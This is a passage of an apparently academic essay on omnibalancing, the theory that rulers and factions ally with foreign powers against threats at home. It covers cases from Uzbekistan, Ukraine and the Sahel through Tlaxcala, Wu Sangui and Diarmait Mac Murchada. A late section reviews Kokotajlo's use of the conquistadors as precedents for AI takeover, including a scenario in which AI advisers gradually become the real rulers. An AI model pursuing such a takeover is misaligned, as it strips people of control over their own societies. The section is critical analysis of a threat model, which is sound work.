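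Miller's framework has two variables, internal threats to the leader and economic dependence on Russia. The threats include peaceful opposition from parties, protesters and the press, although violence counts for more. He measures a country's dependence by how much of its trade is with Russia, whether it needs Russian energy, and whether it can get money elsewhere. In the 1990s, getting money elsewhere usually meant satisfying the International Monetary Fund that the country was reforming. Miller judges how closely a government worked with Russia by their military meetings, joint training, arms transfers and the agreements the government signed, including those of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association of former Soviet republics.

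The two variables are not equally important. A leader in fear of being overthrown needs a protector, whereas dependence mostly limits what a secure leader can do. A high threat with low dependence should therefore produce a stronger attachment to Russia than a low threat with high dependence. Miller's predictions for the two countries he studied look roughly like this:

| Country and period | Internal threat | Dependence on Russia | Predicted policy | What the government did |
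|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan, early 1990s | High | High | Strongly pro-Russian | Joined a collective security treaty with Russia |
| Uzbekistan, 1997 to early 1999 | Low | Low | Independent, possibly anti-Russian | Let its membership of the treaty lapse |
| Uzbekistan, mid-1999 to 2001 | High | Low | Strongly to moderately pro-Russian | Resumed some security cooperation |
| Ukraine, 1991 to 1994 | Low, then rising | High | At least weakly pro-Russian | Tried to cut its economic ties with Russia |
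| Ukraine, 1994 to 2000 | Moderate | High | Moderately pro-Russian | Drifted slowly back towards Russia |
| Ukraine, late 2000 to 2001 | High | High | Strongly pro-Russian | Had its closest ties with Russia in a decade |

Uzbekistan is the better case. President Islam Karimov joined the security treaty when civil war broke out in neighbouring Tajikistan, fearing that it would spread. He made the country self-sufficient in oil by 1995, ending its most important form of dependence, and moved away from Russia as the Tajik war wound down. In the summers of 1999 and 2000, Islamist fighters operating from Tajikistan and Afghanistan entered the Ferghana Valley region, and Karimov turned back to Moscow for help. Russia mattered less after September 2001, when the United States was also willing to help him against the Islamists.

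Walt's theory does not easily explain this pattern. The Islamists had few men and no heavy weapons, and Miller points out that they would score low on Walt's list of factors. Yet Karimov seems to have worried more about a few hundred fighters who wanted to overthrow him than about the hostile Taliban army next door. The Taliban government in Afghanistan sheltered the Islamists and was arguably the real threat, but Karimov left the security treaty several months after it captured the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif, close to the Uzbek border, in August 1998.

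Miller's framework does not fit this case perfectly. In February 1999 car bombs exploded near government buildings in Tashkent, in what Karimov described as an attempt to kill him, yet he still let the treaty lapse that spring. He turned back to Russia only after the summer raids. The framework does not predict how long a leader takes to respond, so a historian could easily defend it by counting a late response as consistent with it.

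Later events are a fairer test, because Miller finished the dissertation in 2002. In May 2005 Uzbek troops fired on a crowd in the city of Andijan, killing several hundred people by most independent estimates. Western governments demanded an international inquiry, while Russia and China backed Karimov. He gave the Americans six months to leave their air base at Karshi-Khanabad and signed an alliance treaty with Russia in November. The United States was still the stronger power, but Russia did not question him about Andijan. His choice closely fits David's rule about choosing the patron that will do whatever is necessary.

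Ukraine fits less neatly. It depended heavily on Russian energy throughout the decade, and Miller's framework never predicts that a highly dependent country will turn against Russia. But the first president, Leonid Kravchuk, tried to break the economic ties. This caused a severe economic crisis, and he lost the 1994 election to Leonid Kuchma, who had promised better relations with Moscow. Miller counts this in favour of the framework, but it is evidence that ignoring dependence can hurt a leader, not that dependence explains what leaders choose.

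The episode that best supports David's theory came in late 2000, when secret recordings appeared to link Kuchma to the murder of a journalist, Georgiy Gongadze, and large protests followed. Kuchma moved quickly towards Russia. Nakamura, summarising a 2005 article by Miller and Arkady Toritsyn, reports a 52-point plan for military cooperation in January 2001 and Russian promises in February to cooperate on energy, industry and high technology. Kuchma also sacked the reformist energy minister, Yulia Tymoshenko, and in May replaced the pro-Western prime minister, Viktor Yushchenko. But in September 2000, about two months before the recordings became public, he had dismissed a foreign minister whom Moscow disliked. The scandal sped up a shift that was already under way, and Western governments were by then tired of his unkept promises of reform.

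A more general weakness is how Miller measures fear. Because leaders will not discuss their own insecurity, he infers it partly from what they do about it. That is reasonable when they order a police crackdown, but it becomes circular if a turn to Russia itself counts as a sign of fear. Miller mostly avoids this problem, since outsiders can observe the Tajik war and the Gongadze protests. He presents the two countries only as a first check on whether the framework is plausible, and nine other former Soviet republics within its scope remain to be tested.

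### Jordan, China and the Arab monarchies

Kuchma kept his office partly by handing out favours to powerful businessmen, while Karimov crushed his opponents. Harknett and VanDenBerg had already allowed for both responses in their 1997 version of the theory, which they called omnialignment. They applied it to Jordan during the crisis that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990.

King Hussein of Jordan depended heavily on money from the United States and the Gulf monarchies, who all wanted him in the coalition against Iraq, but he refused to join. Jordan had a large Palestinian population, and Saddam Hussein had linked any Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait to an Israeli withdrawal from occupied Arab land. Crowds in Jordan cheered for Iraq. The king had faced serious riots over prices in April 1989 and then allowed an election in which Islamists won over a third of the seats. On the omnialignment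 reading, he appeased the Jordanian public because opposing Iraq would have turned a foreign problem into a revolution at home.

Washington and the Gulf states cut their aid to Jordan over King Hussein's support for Iraq, and around 300,000 people, mostly of Palestinian origin, came to Jordan from the Gulf after losing their jobs and homes. Once the war was over and his own people no longer demanded that he support Iraq, he repaired relations with the United States. In October 1991 Jordan took part in the American-sponsored peace conference in Madrid.

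Jordan might have stayed out for other reasons. Iraq was a stronger neighbour, a leading customer for Jordanian goods and an important source of oil, which would have made any Jordanian government cautious. These reasons less easily explain why the king gave up so much Gulf money, but they make the case less than decisive. The case also fits poorly with David's original version of the theory, under which a threatened king should take the patron's money and use it against his opponents. Harknett and VanDenBerg changed the theory to fit Jordan, so Jordan cannot also be good evidence for the changed theory.

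Nael Shama suggests that leaders appease only serious foreign threats and resist minor ones. This refinement might help make the theory testable again, because large concessions by a frightened ruler to a minor enemy would contradict it.

Taylor Fravel applied the idea to China, which David had left out of the Third World. In a 2005 article in *International Security*, Fravel found that China's leaders had offered compromises in seventeen of the country's twenty-three territorial disputes since 1949, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. Many of the compromises came in the early 1960s, after a revolt in Tibet and a catastrophic famine, when China settled with Burma, Nepal, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. Another group followed the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and unrest in Xinjiang, when China settled its borders with the new Central Asian states. In exchange, China wanted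 its neighbours to recognise its rule over the frontier regions and to deny help to rebels there.

Insecurity at home made China's leaders readier to trade land for cooperation. This is strong evidence for David's idea that leaders will appease foreign rivals to deal with threats at home, since a popular rival theory holds that insecure governments pick fights abroad to distract their people. It does not show that insecure leaders always appease, and a compromise also depends on the rival accepting it. China offered India a compromise in 1960 and, when that failed, went to war with India in 1962, while the regime was still recovering from the famine.

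In a *Security Studies* article on alliance choices in the Gulf, the American scholar Gregory Gause argued that Arab rulers there feared foreign appeals to their own subjects more than foreign armies. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, the new government in Tehran endangered the region's ruling families by denouncing monarchy as un-Islamic and calling on people in neighbouring states to rise up. Saudi Arabia and the smaller monarchies backed Iraq when it attacked Iran in 1980, although Iraq was itself a powerful neighbour with ambitions in the Gulf and would invade Kuwait ten years later.

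Gause's account lies between Walt's and David's. Walt's list of what makes a state threatening includes perceived intentions, and a neighbour that tries to start a revolution clearly has hostile ones. But such a neighbour aims to harm the ruler through the ruler's own subjects, as in David's account. Iran was both an external and an internal threat to the Gulf monarchies, so they did not have to choose between the two.

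Most of these studies concern the Cold War or its immediate aftermath. Stutheit's 2024 dissertation, *Omnibalancing for all*, applies the theory to poorer states that feel threatened by China. Its hypothesis is that a leader will appease China if three conditions all hold: someone at home threatens the leader's position, China threatens the state, and the leader lacks the resources to resist both threats. The third condition allows another test of the theory. A rich government with a dangerous opposition should be able to resist China, so if it appeases China anyway, it must have some other reason. The dissertation's text is under embargo until July 2027, so only its hypothesis and design are public.

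### Few statistical tests

The few statistical tests of omnibalancing have mostly studied treaties. Nakamura's is the most direct. Besides puzzling results on domestic threats, Nakamura found no significant effect of external threats and takes this as support for David. But the standard error was larger than the estimate, so the result is consistent with external threats making alliances more likely, less likely or neither.

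Nakamura also tested whether alliances kept leaders in power. Among 932 Third World leaders, those with a defence pact had about a 20% lower risk of losing office at any given time than those without one, after controlling for regime type and several other factors. The risk was about 35% lower for leaders allied with Russia or the Soviet Union and about 64% lower for those allied with China, but about 38% higher for those allied with the United States. American military aid may have reduced the risk slightly, though the evidence is weak, and economic aid made no detectable difference.

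The results are consistent with David's claim that rulers gain safety from alliances, and the overall effect of a defence pact is large enough to matter to a president who fears losing power. But the results are too weak to show that dictators are right to prefer Moscow and Beijing. China has had very few defence treaties, and one of them is with North Korea, where Kim Il Sung ruled for more than forty years. Most of the Third World countries with American defence treaties were in Latin America, where many presidents had to leave after a single term. Patrons may also prefer rulers who already look likely to last.

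Earlier researchers had struggled to find a consistent link between external threats and the formation of alliances. Edry, Johnson and Leeds (2021) argue in *Threats at Home and Abroad* that this is because many threats come from inside a state or from groups that cross borders. They argue that states form alliances in response to both external threats and internal ones, meaning conditions that make civil war more likely. This claim is milder than David's, since it does not require internal threats to matter more than foreign ones.

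Counting treaties also misses much of the realignment that the theory tries to explain. Ethiopia and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of friendship only in November 1978, after the weapons and the Cubans had arrived and the Somali army had left. Kuchma never made a formal alliance with Russia. A dataset of treaties would therefore show Ethiopia's realignment at least a year late and omit Kuchma's.

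### The Gulf in 2026 and the Sahel

Researchers now apply the theory to two regions where rulers have been reconsidering their patrons. In the Gulf, they ask whether American bases still protect the monarchies that host them. During the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Iran struck back at American forces in the region and at infrastructure in the Gulf states. In *War, Vulnerability & Omnibalancing*, a policy brief for the Fiker Institute, Al-Jufairi calls this a basing paradox because hosting American forces deters attack but also makes the host a target. Al-Jufairi expects the monarchies to keep their ties to the United States while building shared early warning, joint command and partnerships with other powers.

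Al-Jufairi describes this behaviour as omnibalancing, but most of the evidence in the brief concerns Iranian missiles. Walt's theory would also predict that a government under fire from a neighbour would want better air defences. Al-Jufairi also argues that a ruler may lose support at home if people see the country as a launchpad for somebody else's war. That is plausible, and it might explain why Gulf governments insist that nobody may use their territory for attacks. But the brief does not compare rulers who feared their subjects with rulers who did not, so it cannot show that this fear changed anyone's choice. *The Return of Great-Power Competition to the Middle East*, published in *Middle East Policy*, makes a broader version of the argument, using omnialignment to study how regional governments exploit rivalry between the United States, Russia and China for their own purposes at home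 and abroad.

Bahrain in 2011 is a clearer Gulf case. Protesters, many of them from the country's Shia majority, occupied a square in the capital to demand reforms, and some wanted to end the Sunni monarchy. The United States had a major naval base there and could have defended Bahrain from almost any invader, but it urged the king to compromise. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 soldiers and police, and the monarchy cleared the square. The royal family got more help against its own subjects from Saudi Arabia, which was weaker than the United States but shared the family's fears.

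In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, military juntas have replaced France with Russia as a security partner. Officers took power in Mali in August 2020 and again in May 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in July 2023. All three countries were fighting jihadist insurgents. France had about 5,000 troops in the region at the peak of its operation. Russian mercenaries from the Wagner Group reached Mali in December 2021. French forces left Mali in 2022, Burkina Faso in early 2023 and Niger by the end of 2023. American troops left Niger in 2024. Russia's defence ministry later replaced Wagner with its own force, the Africa Corps.

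Wagner was less useful against the jihadists than the French had been, with roughly 1,000 men in Mali and far less air power and intelligence. But the juntas also had to worry about other officers, and about foreign governments that wanted them to hold elections. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) imposed heavy sanctions on Mali in January 2022 after the junta postponed elections, and in 2023 it threatened to use force to restore Niger's elected president. Russia made no such demands. When about a hundred Russian soldiers arrived in Burkina Faso in January 2024, the Africa Corps announced that their tasks included protecting the country's leader, Ibrahim Traoré.

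David's theory explains this better than Walt's, and better than a theory in which rulers simply fear rebels. The juntas appear to have accepted weaker help against the insurgents in return for stronger help against people who wanted to remove them from office. But the break with France may have had other causes. France announced in June 2021, six months before Wagner arrived, that it would wind down its operation, and Mali's prime minister accused it of abandoning the country. Years of French fighting had failed to stop the insurgency, and many people in all three countries resented the former colonial power, so expelling its troops was popular. A junta without an electoral mandate needs popularity, so the expulsions could also count as protection against internal threats, but an elected government might have done the same.

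Russian help has not defeated the insurgents. In July 2024 Tuareg rebels and jihadists killed dozens of Wagner fighters near Tinzaouaten, in northern Mali. In the autumn of 2025 jihadists cut off much of the fuel supply to Bamako, the capital. All three juntas were still in office at the end of that year.

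## Factions and exiles who brought in an outside power

The officers who brought Russian soldiers to the Sahel had already taken power. People out of power have less to bargain with. A president can offer a patron a naval base or a vote at the United Nations, but a faction or an exile can usually offer only local help now and promises about what will happen after victory.

### Corcyra and the promises of exiles

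In 427 BC the Greek city of Corcyra, on the island now called Corfu, was allied with Athens in the war against Sparta. In *The Civil War at Corcyra*, the Athenian historian Thucydides traces the fighting there to some Corcyraean prisoners of war whom Corinth, an ally of Sparta, had sent home. Corinth had officially released them on a guarantee of 800 talents, but they had actually agreed to bring their city over to Corinth. They prosecuted Peithias, the leader of the popular party, for enslaving Corcyra to Athens. He was acquitted, then took five of the richest of them to court and won. When they learned that he also wanted a full alliance with Athens, they burst into the council with daggers and killed him and sixty others.

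Both parties then offered freedom to the slaves in the countryside, most of whom joined the popular party, while the oligarchs brought in 800 mercenaries from the mainland. Twelve Athenian ships arrived, and their commander tried to reconcile the two sides. A fleet of 53 ships from Sparta's alliance then won a battle offshore, but it left on news that 60 more Athenian ships were coming. During the seven days that this second Athenian fleet stayed, the popular party killed those it regarded as enemies. Some people were killed merely because their killers owed them money.

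Thucydides thought that the same thing later happened in much of the Greek world, as popular leaders tried to bring in the Athenians and oligarchs the Spartans. He writes that in peacetime they would have had neither the pretext nor the wish to do so, but in war an alliance was "always at the command of either faction". The Corcyraeans already had many reasons to hate one another, but the war made each faction useful to a great power that was looking for allies. This explanation is convincing, although Thucydides does not say how many cities had the same quarrels and opportunity but stayed peaceful.

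The sixteenth-century Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli warns rulers against trusting exiles in a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, titled *Of the danger of trusting banished men* in the Standard Ebooks edition. He argues that exiles will drop their patron as soon as they find another way home. They also want to return so badly that they believe many things that are untrue and misrepresent others on purpose, so the patron gets a false picture of the country. His main example is Alexander of Epirus, whom exiles from Lucania, in southern Italy, invited to invade. They killed him when their countrymen offered to let them come home in exchange.

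Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, the exile Ahmed Chalabi and his Iraqi National Congress put American officials and journalists in touch with defectors whose stories about hidden weapons turned out to be false. Machiavelli had warned rulers against trusting exiles, but he did not consider the risk to the exile, who has to guess what the patron will do after winning.

### Tlaxcala and Cortés

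Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces in the highlands east of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Its great foreign enemy, the Aztecs and their allies, had surrounded it and cut off much of its trade, including its supply of salt. The American historian Ross Hassig argues in *Xicotencatl* that two provinces were also competing for control within Tlaxcala. Ocotelolco, under its king Maxixcatl, had the main market. Tizatlan had the army, which Xicotencatl the Younger commanded on behalf of his blind and elderly father. Hassig thinks the two men would probably have disagreed on any question with a reasonable case on both sides.

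The Spanish adventurer Hernán Cortés arrived in September 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and Xicotencatl fought him. By Hassig's account the Tlaxcalans were winning. Almost a fifth of the Spaniards were dead, and the rest were short of food and ammunition. But Tlaxcalan losses were heavy too, and the fighting had shown how the Spaniards could help Tlaxcala. Armies in central Mexico found it very hard to break each other's formations because they had the same weapons. Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen could break them, and Tlaxcala had plenty of warriors to send through the gap. The council ordered Xicotencatl to stop. He refused until the commander of Maxixcatl's forces withdrew from the battlefield and left him with too few men.

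The Tlaxcalans' view of their new ally is harder to establish. *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl, Tlaxcala Chief* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces in English a letter in which Cortés told his king that Xicotencatl came with about fifty leading men to ask for pardon and admission to the royal service. But the Tlaxcalans behaved more like partners than subjects, giving the Spanish captains their daughters in marriage, as local rulers did to seal alliances. Soon afterwards Cortés massacred the nobles of Cholula, a nearby city that had recently gone over to the Aztecs. The Spaniards said they had discovered a plot. Hassig doubts it, and suggests that the Tlaxcalans steered Cortés there to test his loyalty and to restore Maxixcatl's influence in the city. His suggestion fits the events but is an inference from who benefited.

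In the summer of 1520, the Tlaxcalans had a second chance to choose between Cortés and the Aztecs. Cortés had fled Tenochtitlan after losing more than 865 Spaniards and about 1,000 Tlaxcalans, and the new Aztec ruler, Cuitlahuac, sent envoys offering peace, an alliance, and the salt, cloaks and gold that Tlaxcala lacked. *La alianza hispano tlaxcalteca* (Vázquez Morales, 2020) describes the debate. Xicotencatl wanted to accept and finish off the Spaniards. Maxixcatl answered that the Aztecs would break their promises as soon as the Spaniards were dead. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because the promiser will later have the power and the motive to break it. Maxixcatl called Xicotencatl a coward and a traitor and pushed him down some steps. The council sent the envoys home and demanded more from Cortés, including lordship over Cholula and two other cities.

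Maxixcatl evidently applied this reasoning more readily to the Aztecs than to the Spaniards. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for generations, while the Spaniards were few, wounded and dependent on Tlaxcalan food, and he could not have known how many more would come.

People in Tlaxcala still argue about whether the alliance dates from 23 September 1519, when Cortés entered the city, or from 1520. Vázquez Morales prefers 1520, because by then each side knew the other and what it could get. That seems right, and it makes the choice more revealing, because the Tlaxcalans had by then seen the massacre at Cholula and knew how Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage, and they still chose him. The details of the Tlaxcalans' own debate over the alliance are less certain. Hassig points out that the stories about Xicotencatl's treachery emerged decades later, and that Cortés never mentions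 Xicotencatl's opposition.

Neither leader lived to see the result. Maxixcatl died of smallpox in late 1520, and his successor was a boy of twelve or thirteen. The following spring Cortés hanged Xicotencatl, supposedly for deserting. Hassig notes that other allies went home during the war without being punished, and concludes that both Cortés and Xicotencatl's rivals in Tlaxcala wanted to get rid of him. Hassig also infers that Xicotencatl had opposed the Spaniards mainly because Maxixcatl supported them, since he took no recorded action against them in the months between the two deaths, when nobody at home could easily have stopped him. If so, rivalry at home led him to oppose an outside power rather than side with one, and he lost interest when his rival died. But the record is patchy, so four months without recorded action is weak evidence.

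Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, and Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries. The Spaniards largely ignored Cortés's promises, which was easy because the promises were never written down. *Privilege Campaigning in Tlaxcala* (Smith, 2019), drawing on the historian Charles Gibson, describes how the town council petitioned the Crown for decades, supporting its case with a long painted history of Tlaxcala's services in the war. In 1585 the Crown exempted Tlaxcala from tribute. The Tlaxcalans had to keep defending their status, and the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* includes a collection of royal concessions dating from 1732 to 1808. They did much worse than Maxixcatl had hoped, but better than most of their neighbours.

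### Wu Sangui and the Manchus

In the spring of 1644 Wu Sangui commanded perhaps 40,000 or 50,000 Ming troops near the Shanhai Pass, where the Great Wall of China meets the sea. For decades the Ming dynasty had been fighting the Manchus, a people from beyond the Wall whose rulers had founded a rival dynasty, the Qing. In April a rebel army under Li Zicheng captured Beijing, the Ming capital, and the emperor hanged himself. Li held Wu's father there and demanded Wu's surrender. When Wu refused, Li marched against him, leaving him between the rebels and the Manchus.

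Wu wrote to Dorgon, the Manchu regent, offering treasure and some territory in return for troops to help him destroy the rebels. He suggested that the Manchus come through passes further west while his army advanced from the east, so he was apparently not planning to hand over the gate he was guarding. Dorgon replied by promising Wu land and the title of prince if he submitted. With Li's army almost at the pass, Wu had no time to negotiate. He submitted to Dorgon on the morning of 27 May, let the Manchus in, and helped them rout Li the same day. The Manchus entered Beijing in early June, and their dynasty lasted until 1912.

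Wu had some reason to think he could use the Manchus and survive. They had raided northern China several times since 1629, each time going home with captives and plunder. They also treated useful defectors well, including Wu's uncle, the general Zu Dashou. Wu might therefore have expected them to leave again, or to treat him well if they stayed. They stayed, and he did well under them.

In the popular version, Wu was about to surrender to Li when he learned that one of Li's generals had taken his concubine, Chen Yuanyuan. A famous poem by his contemporary Wu Weiye describes his rage over a beautiful woman. Many modern historians doubt this story, and Wu Sangui had enough other motives. His father was a hostage, Li's men were torturing Ming officials for money, and a general with an army could expect better terms from Dorgon than from Li. Wu presented himself as the avenger of the dead emperor.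 That is hard to accept as his main motive, since in 1662 he put the last serious Ming claimant to death.

After his defeat, Li killed Wu's father and much of his family. The Manchus kept their promise to Wu for nearly thirty years. They made him a prince, and he ran the south-western province of Yunnan almost as his own kingdom. In 1673 the Kangxi emperor decided to abolish the princedom, and Wu rebelled. He declared himself emperor in 1678 and died a few months later. By the end of 1681 the Qing had crushed the revolt and Wu's grandson had killed himself.

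Wu may have done little to bring in the Manchus. Dorgon's army was already marching south to exploit the collapse of the Ming when Wu's letter reached it. Wu shortened its route and added a strong army to its side. Without his help, the Manchus might have had to fight both him and Li.

### Diarmait Mac Murchada and the Normans

Twelfth-century Ireland had many kings, and the strongest of them claimed to be high king. Diarmait Mac Murchada, king of Leinster in the south-east, lost his throne in 1166, when his protector, the high king, fell from power. The new high king, Ruaidrí Ua Conchobair, drove him out with the help of Tigernán Ua Ruairc, king of Bréifne, and many of Diarmait's own subjects. Tigernán had a grievance against Diarmait, who had carried off his wife, Derbforgaill, in 1152.

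Diarmait sailed to Bristol and went on to France to find Henry II, king of England. Henry was busy with his French lands and sent no army, but he accepted Diarmait's homage and gave him a letter allowing Henry's subjects to help him. Diarmait took the letter to the Norman lords of south Wales. He promised the most important of them, Richard de Clare (known as Strongbow), marriage to his daughter Aífe and the succession to Leinster. Strongbow was out of favour with Henry and had much to gain.

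The appeal probably seemed less extraordinary to Diarmait than it does now. Irish kings had hired foreign fleets and soldiers before. Diarmait was overlord of Dublin, whose ships had served Henry against the Welsh in 1165, so he already had a connection with Henry. He may have thought of the Normans as mercenaries he could pay in land and control afterwards. In 1169, after the first few hundred had helped him recover Leinster, he made peace with Ruaidrí and, according to the chronicler Gerald of Wales, secretly promised to bring over no more foreigners and to send home those he had. In August 1170 Strongbow landed with about 1,200 men, took Waterford, married Aífe, and captured Dublin. Ruaidrí executed Diarmait's son, whom he held hostage.

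Diarmait's motives are uncertain too. Gerald emphasized the abduction of Derbforgaill, but it happened fourteen years before the exile, and a change of high king explains the timing much better. Gerald also reports that Diarmait came to want the high kingship himself. This is believable, but Gerald was related to several of the invaders and had an interest in making their employer look ambitious. The promise to Strongbow is puzzling because under Irish custom a king's successor came from among his male relatives, and Diarmait had no clear right to leave Leinster to a son-in-law. He may have expected to live long enough that this would not matter.

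Diarmait died in May 1171, within a year of the wedding. Strongbow claimed Leinster, and Henry began to worry that one of his own barons was about to become an independent king in Ireland. Henry arrived in October with several hundred knights, took Strongbow's submission and kept Dublin for himself. Most of the Irish kings submitted too, some perhaps because they hoped he would restrain the barons. If so, like Diarmait, they were looking to a more distant power for protection from a nearer one. English governments ruled part or all of Ireland for the next 750 years. Some of Diarmait's descendants still called themselves kings of Leinster in the sixteenth century, but they controlled only part of the old kingdom.

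### Appeals from Venezuela and Iran

María Corina Machado led the opposition to Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The authorities barred her from the July 2024 election. Her replacement, Edmundo González, won about two-thirds of the vote according to the tally sheets the opposition collected, but the electoral council declared Maduro the winner. In the second half of 2025 the United States sent warships to the Caribbean and began destroying boats it said were carrying drugs. Machado supported the campaign and said escalation was the only way to make Maduro leave. She won the Nobel Peace Prize that October and dedicated it partly to the American president, Donald Trump.

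On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized Maduro and flew him to New York to stand trial. Trump said the same day that Machado lacked the support and respect to govern. Instead he dealt with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president two days later. Trump had shown great interest in Venezuelan oil, and an official who already worked with the ministries and the army could deliver it sooner than an opposition leader. Machado visited the White House that month and gave Trump her Nobel medal.

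Iran's best-known exile is Reza Pahlavi, the son of the shah overthrown in the 1979 revolution. When Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, he called on Iranians to rise up against the government. He also said that tens of thousands of officials and members of the security forces had registered to defect. In January 2026 the government put down nationwide protests, killing thousands, and in February he argued that an American attack could save lives. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. In March the clerics chose his son Mojtaba to replace him. There were no defections in those weeks on anything like the scale Pahlavi had described, much as Machiavelli would have predicted. Trump had expressed doubt in January that Iranians would accept Pahlavi as leader.

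The appeals by Machado and Pahlavi may not have made much difference to the American decision, since the United States, like Dorgon, had its own reasons for coming. Both had a better claim than Diarmait to be acting for other people, because Machado's side had very probably won an election and many of the Iranian protesters chanted Pahlavi's name. But neither took power when foreign forces removed the rulers, as the outsider had no need to hand it to them.

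Other opponents of the same governments refused this kind of help. Henrique Capriles, twice the opposition's candidate for president of Venezuela, spoke out against American military action. Narges Mohammadi, an Iranian who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, called for an end to the war in June 2025. Capriles had the same domestic rival and potential outside backer as Machado, and Mohammadi had the same ones as Pahlavi, so these facts alone cannot explain why Machado and Pahlavi chose differently.

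### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) on the website of the research project AI Impacts, brought Tlaxcala into arguments about artificial intelligence. Kokotajlo was replying to people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined, and he offered three counterexamples. Cortés landed with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire in roughly two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

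Kokotajlo says all three succeeded because they had somewhat better technology and somewhat more diplomatic and strategic cunning, gained from experience of earlier conquests. They also recruited local allies. By his figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Later, in a talk transcribed as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle. He imagines an AI version in which humans with AI advisers defeat other humans, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers.

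Readers objected that disease, above all smallpox, was mostly responsible for the conquistadors' victories. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the conquests. He has good replies, since Albuquerque won without an epidemic and smallpox in Mexico also killed the Spaniards' allies, including Maxixcatl. The objection matters even less to the question of why people side with outsiders, because the Tlaxcalans first made an agreement with Cortés in 1519, the year before smallpox reached central Mexico.

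Kokotajlo also wrote down predictions before reading a long nineteenth-century history of the two American conquests, and scored them in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. He ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns, though he said the small fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlan might belong higher. Writing the predictions down first was a good idea, but as one reader pointed out, he was scoring his own answers to rather vague questions.

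His evidence for cunning is weaker. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. But the Spaniards may have had an advantage unrelated to skill, which was that they had no history with anyone there. Any 500 local warriors would have belonged to one of the existing sides, and everyone else would have had old reasons to fear them. Hassig's account also suggests that the Tlaxcalans were already divided when Cortés arrived, and that they were using him at least as deliberately as he was using them. Much the same happened in Texcoco, a city allied with the Aztecs, where Ixtlilxochitl joined Cortés while his rival Coanacoch, the reigning king, stayed on the Aztec side. A commenter on the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall, similarly said that native peoples looked for allies against one another, especially against the strongest local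 power.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only dramatic successes. He says he had never heard of Albuquerque, but guessed that a third example from the same period must exist, and found one. This is some evidence in his favor, but he was looking for another success when he needed a list of attempts. He writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures, which is wrong. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, of whom four are known to have made it back. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in the early 1520s, and Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Another critic, replying to the predictions, argued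 that the Aztec and Inca empires were new and very unpopular, and that the Spaniards had much more trouble with the Maya, who were already fragmented.

Kokotajlo's main claim is only that a small force can *sometimes* take over a much larger society. Cortés is one clear case, which is enough to support the claim despite these failures. But the failures mean we can infer almost nothing from the three conquests about how often this happens.

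### Invitations that nobody remembers

The same weakness affects any list of factions that called in outsiders. Tlaxcala, Wu and Diarmait are famous because the outsider stayed. When the outsider goes home, the invitation is remembered only as a detail of some other event. Henry Tudor won the English crown in 1485 with French money and a force that included many French soldiers, and France did not end up ruling England. Few people outside Belgium have heard that its new king, Leopold I, asked for French help against a Dutch invasion in 1831. A French army arrived, the Dutch withdrew, and the French left within weeks.

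Famous cases can make takeovers by invited outsiders look much more common than they are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that factions invite outsiders a hundred times, and that the outsider takes over in ten cases and leaves in ninety. If historians remember all ten takeovers but only five of the other cases, two in three of the remembered cases will have ended in conquest, when the true figure is one in ten. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the actual error could be larger or smaller.

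A few conditions recur in the three older cases. The people who asked for help were losing, or had already lost, to an enemy close by. The outsider had something they could not get at home, such as horses or a second army. They also had some reason to think they could manage the outsider, since the Spaniards were few, the Manchus had always gone home, and the Normans were working for land.

In all these cases somebody accepted, so they cannot show that the conditions lead people to accept. That would require comparing them with factions that were losing just as badly, had an outsider available and turned it down. Refusals are recorded even less often than successful invitations. Tlaxcala's refusal of Cuitlahuac's offer is an exception, probably because the Spaniards and their allies had good reason to record how Maxixcatl rejected it.

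## Parties and voters in divided democracies

Refusals to side with an outside power are easier to find among voters than among the factions of past wars, because pollsters record both yes and no answers. But most of the relevant surveys come from the United States, where the army does not overthrow presidents. David wrote about rulers who risked execution. If his theory depends on that danger, it should not apply to politicians who can lose an election and run again.

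### An American version of the theory

The American political scientist Daniel Drezner uses David's word more loosely in *How Much Omnibalancing Will There Be in 2024?*, an essay from the end of 2023. He uses it for cases where a country is so fractured that domestic actors prefer to ally with foreign ones to win or keep power. He thinks Democrats and Republicans have drifted far enough apart for this. Foreign governments also have a reason to help one candidate or hurt the other, because the two parties would treat them very differently.

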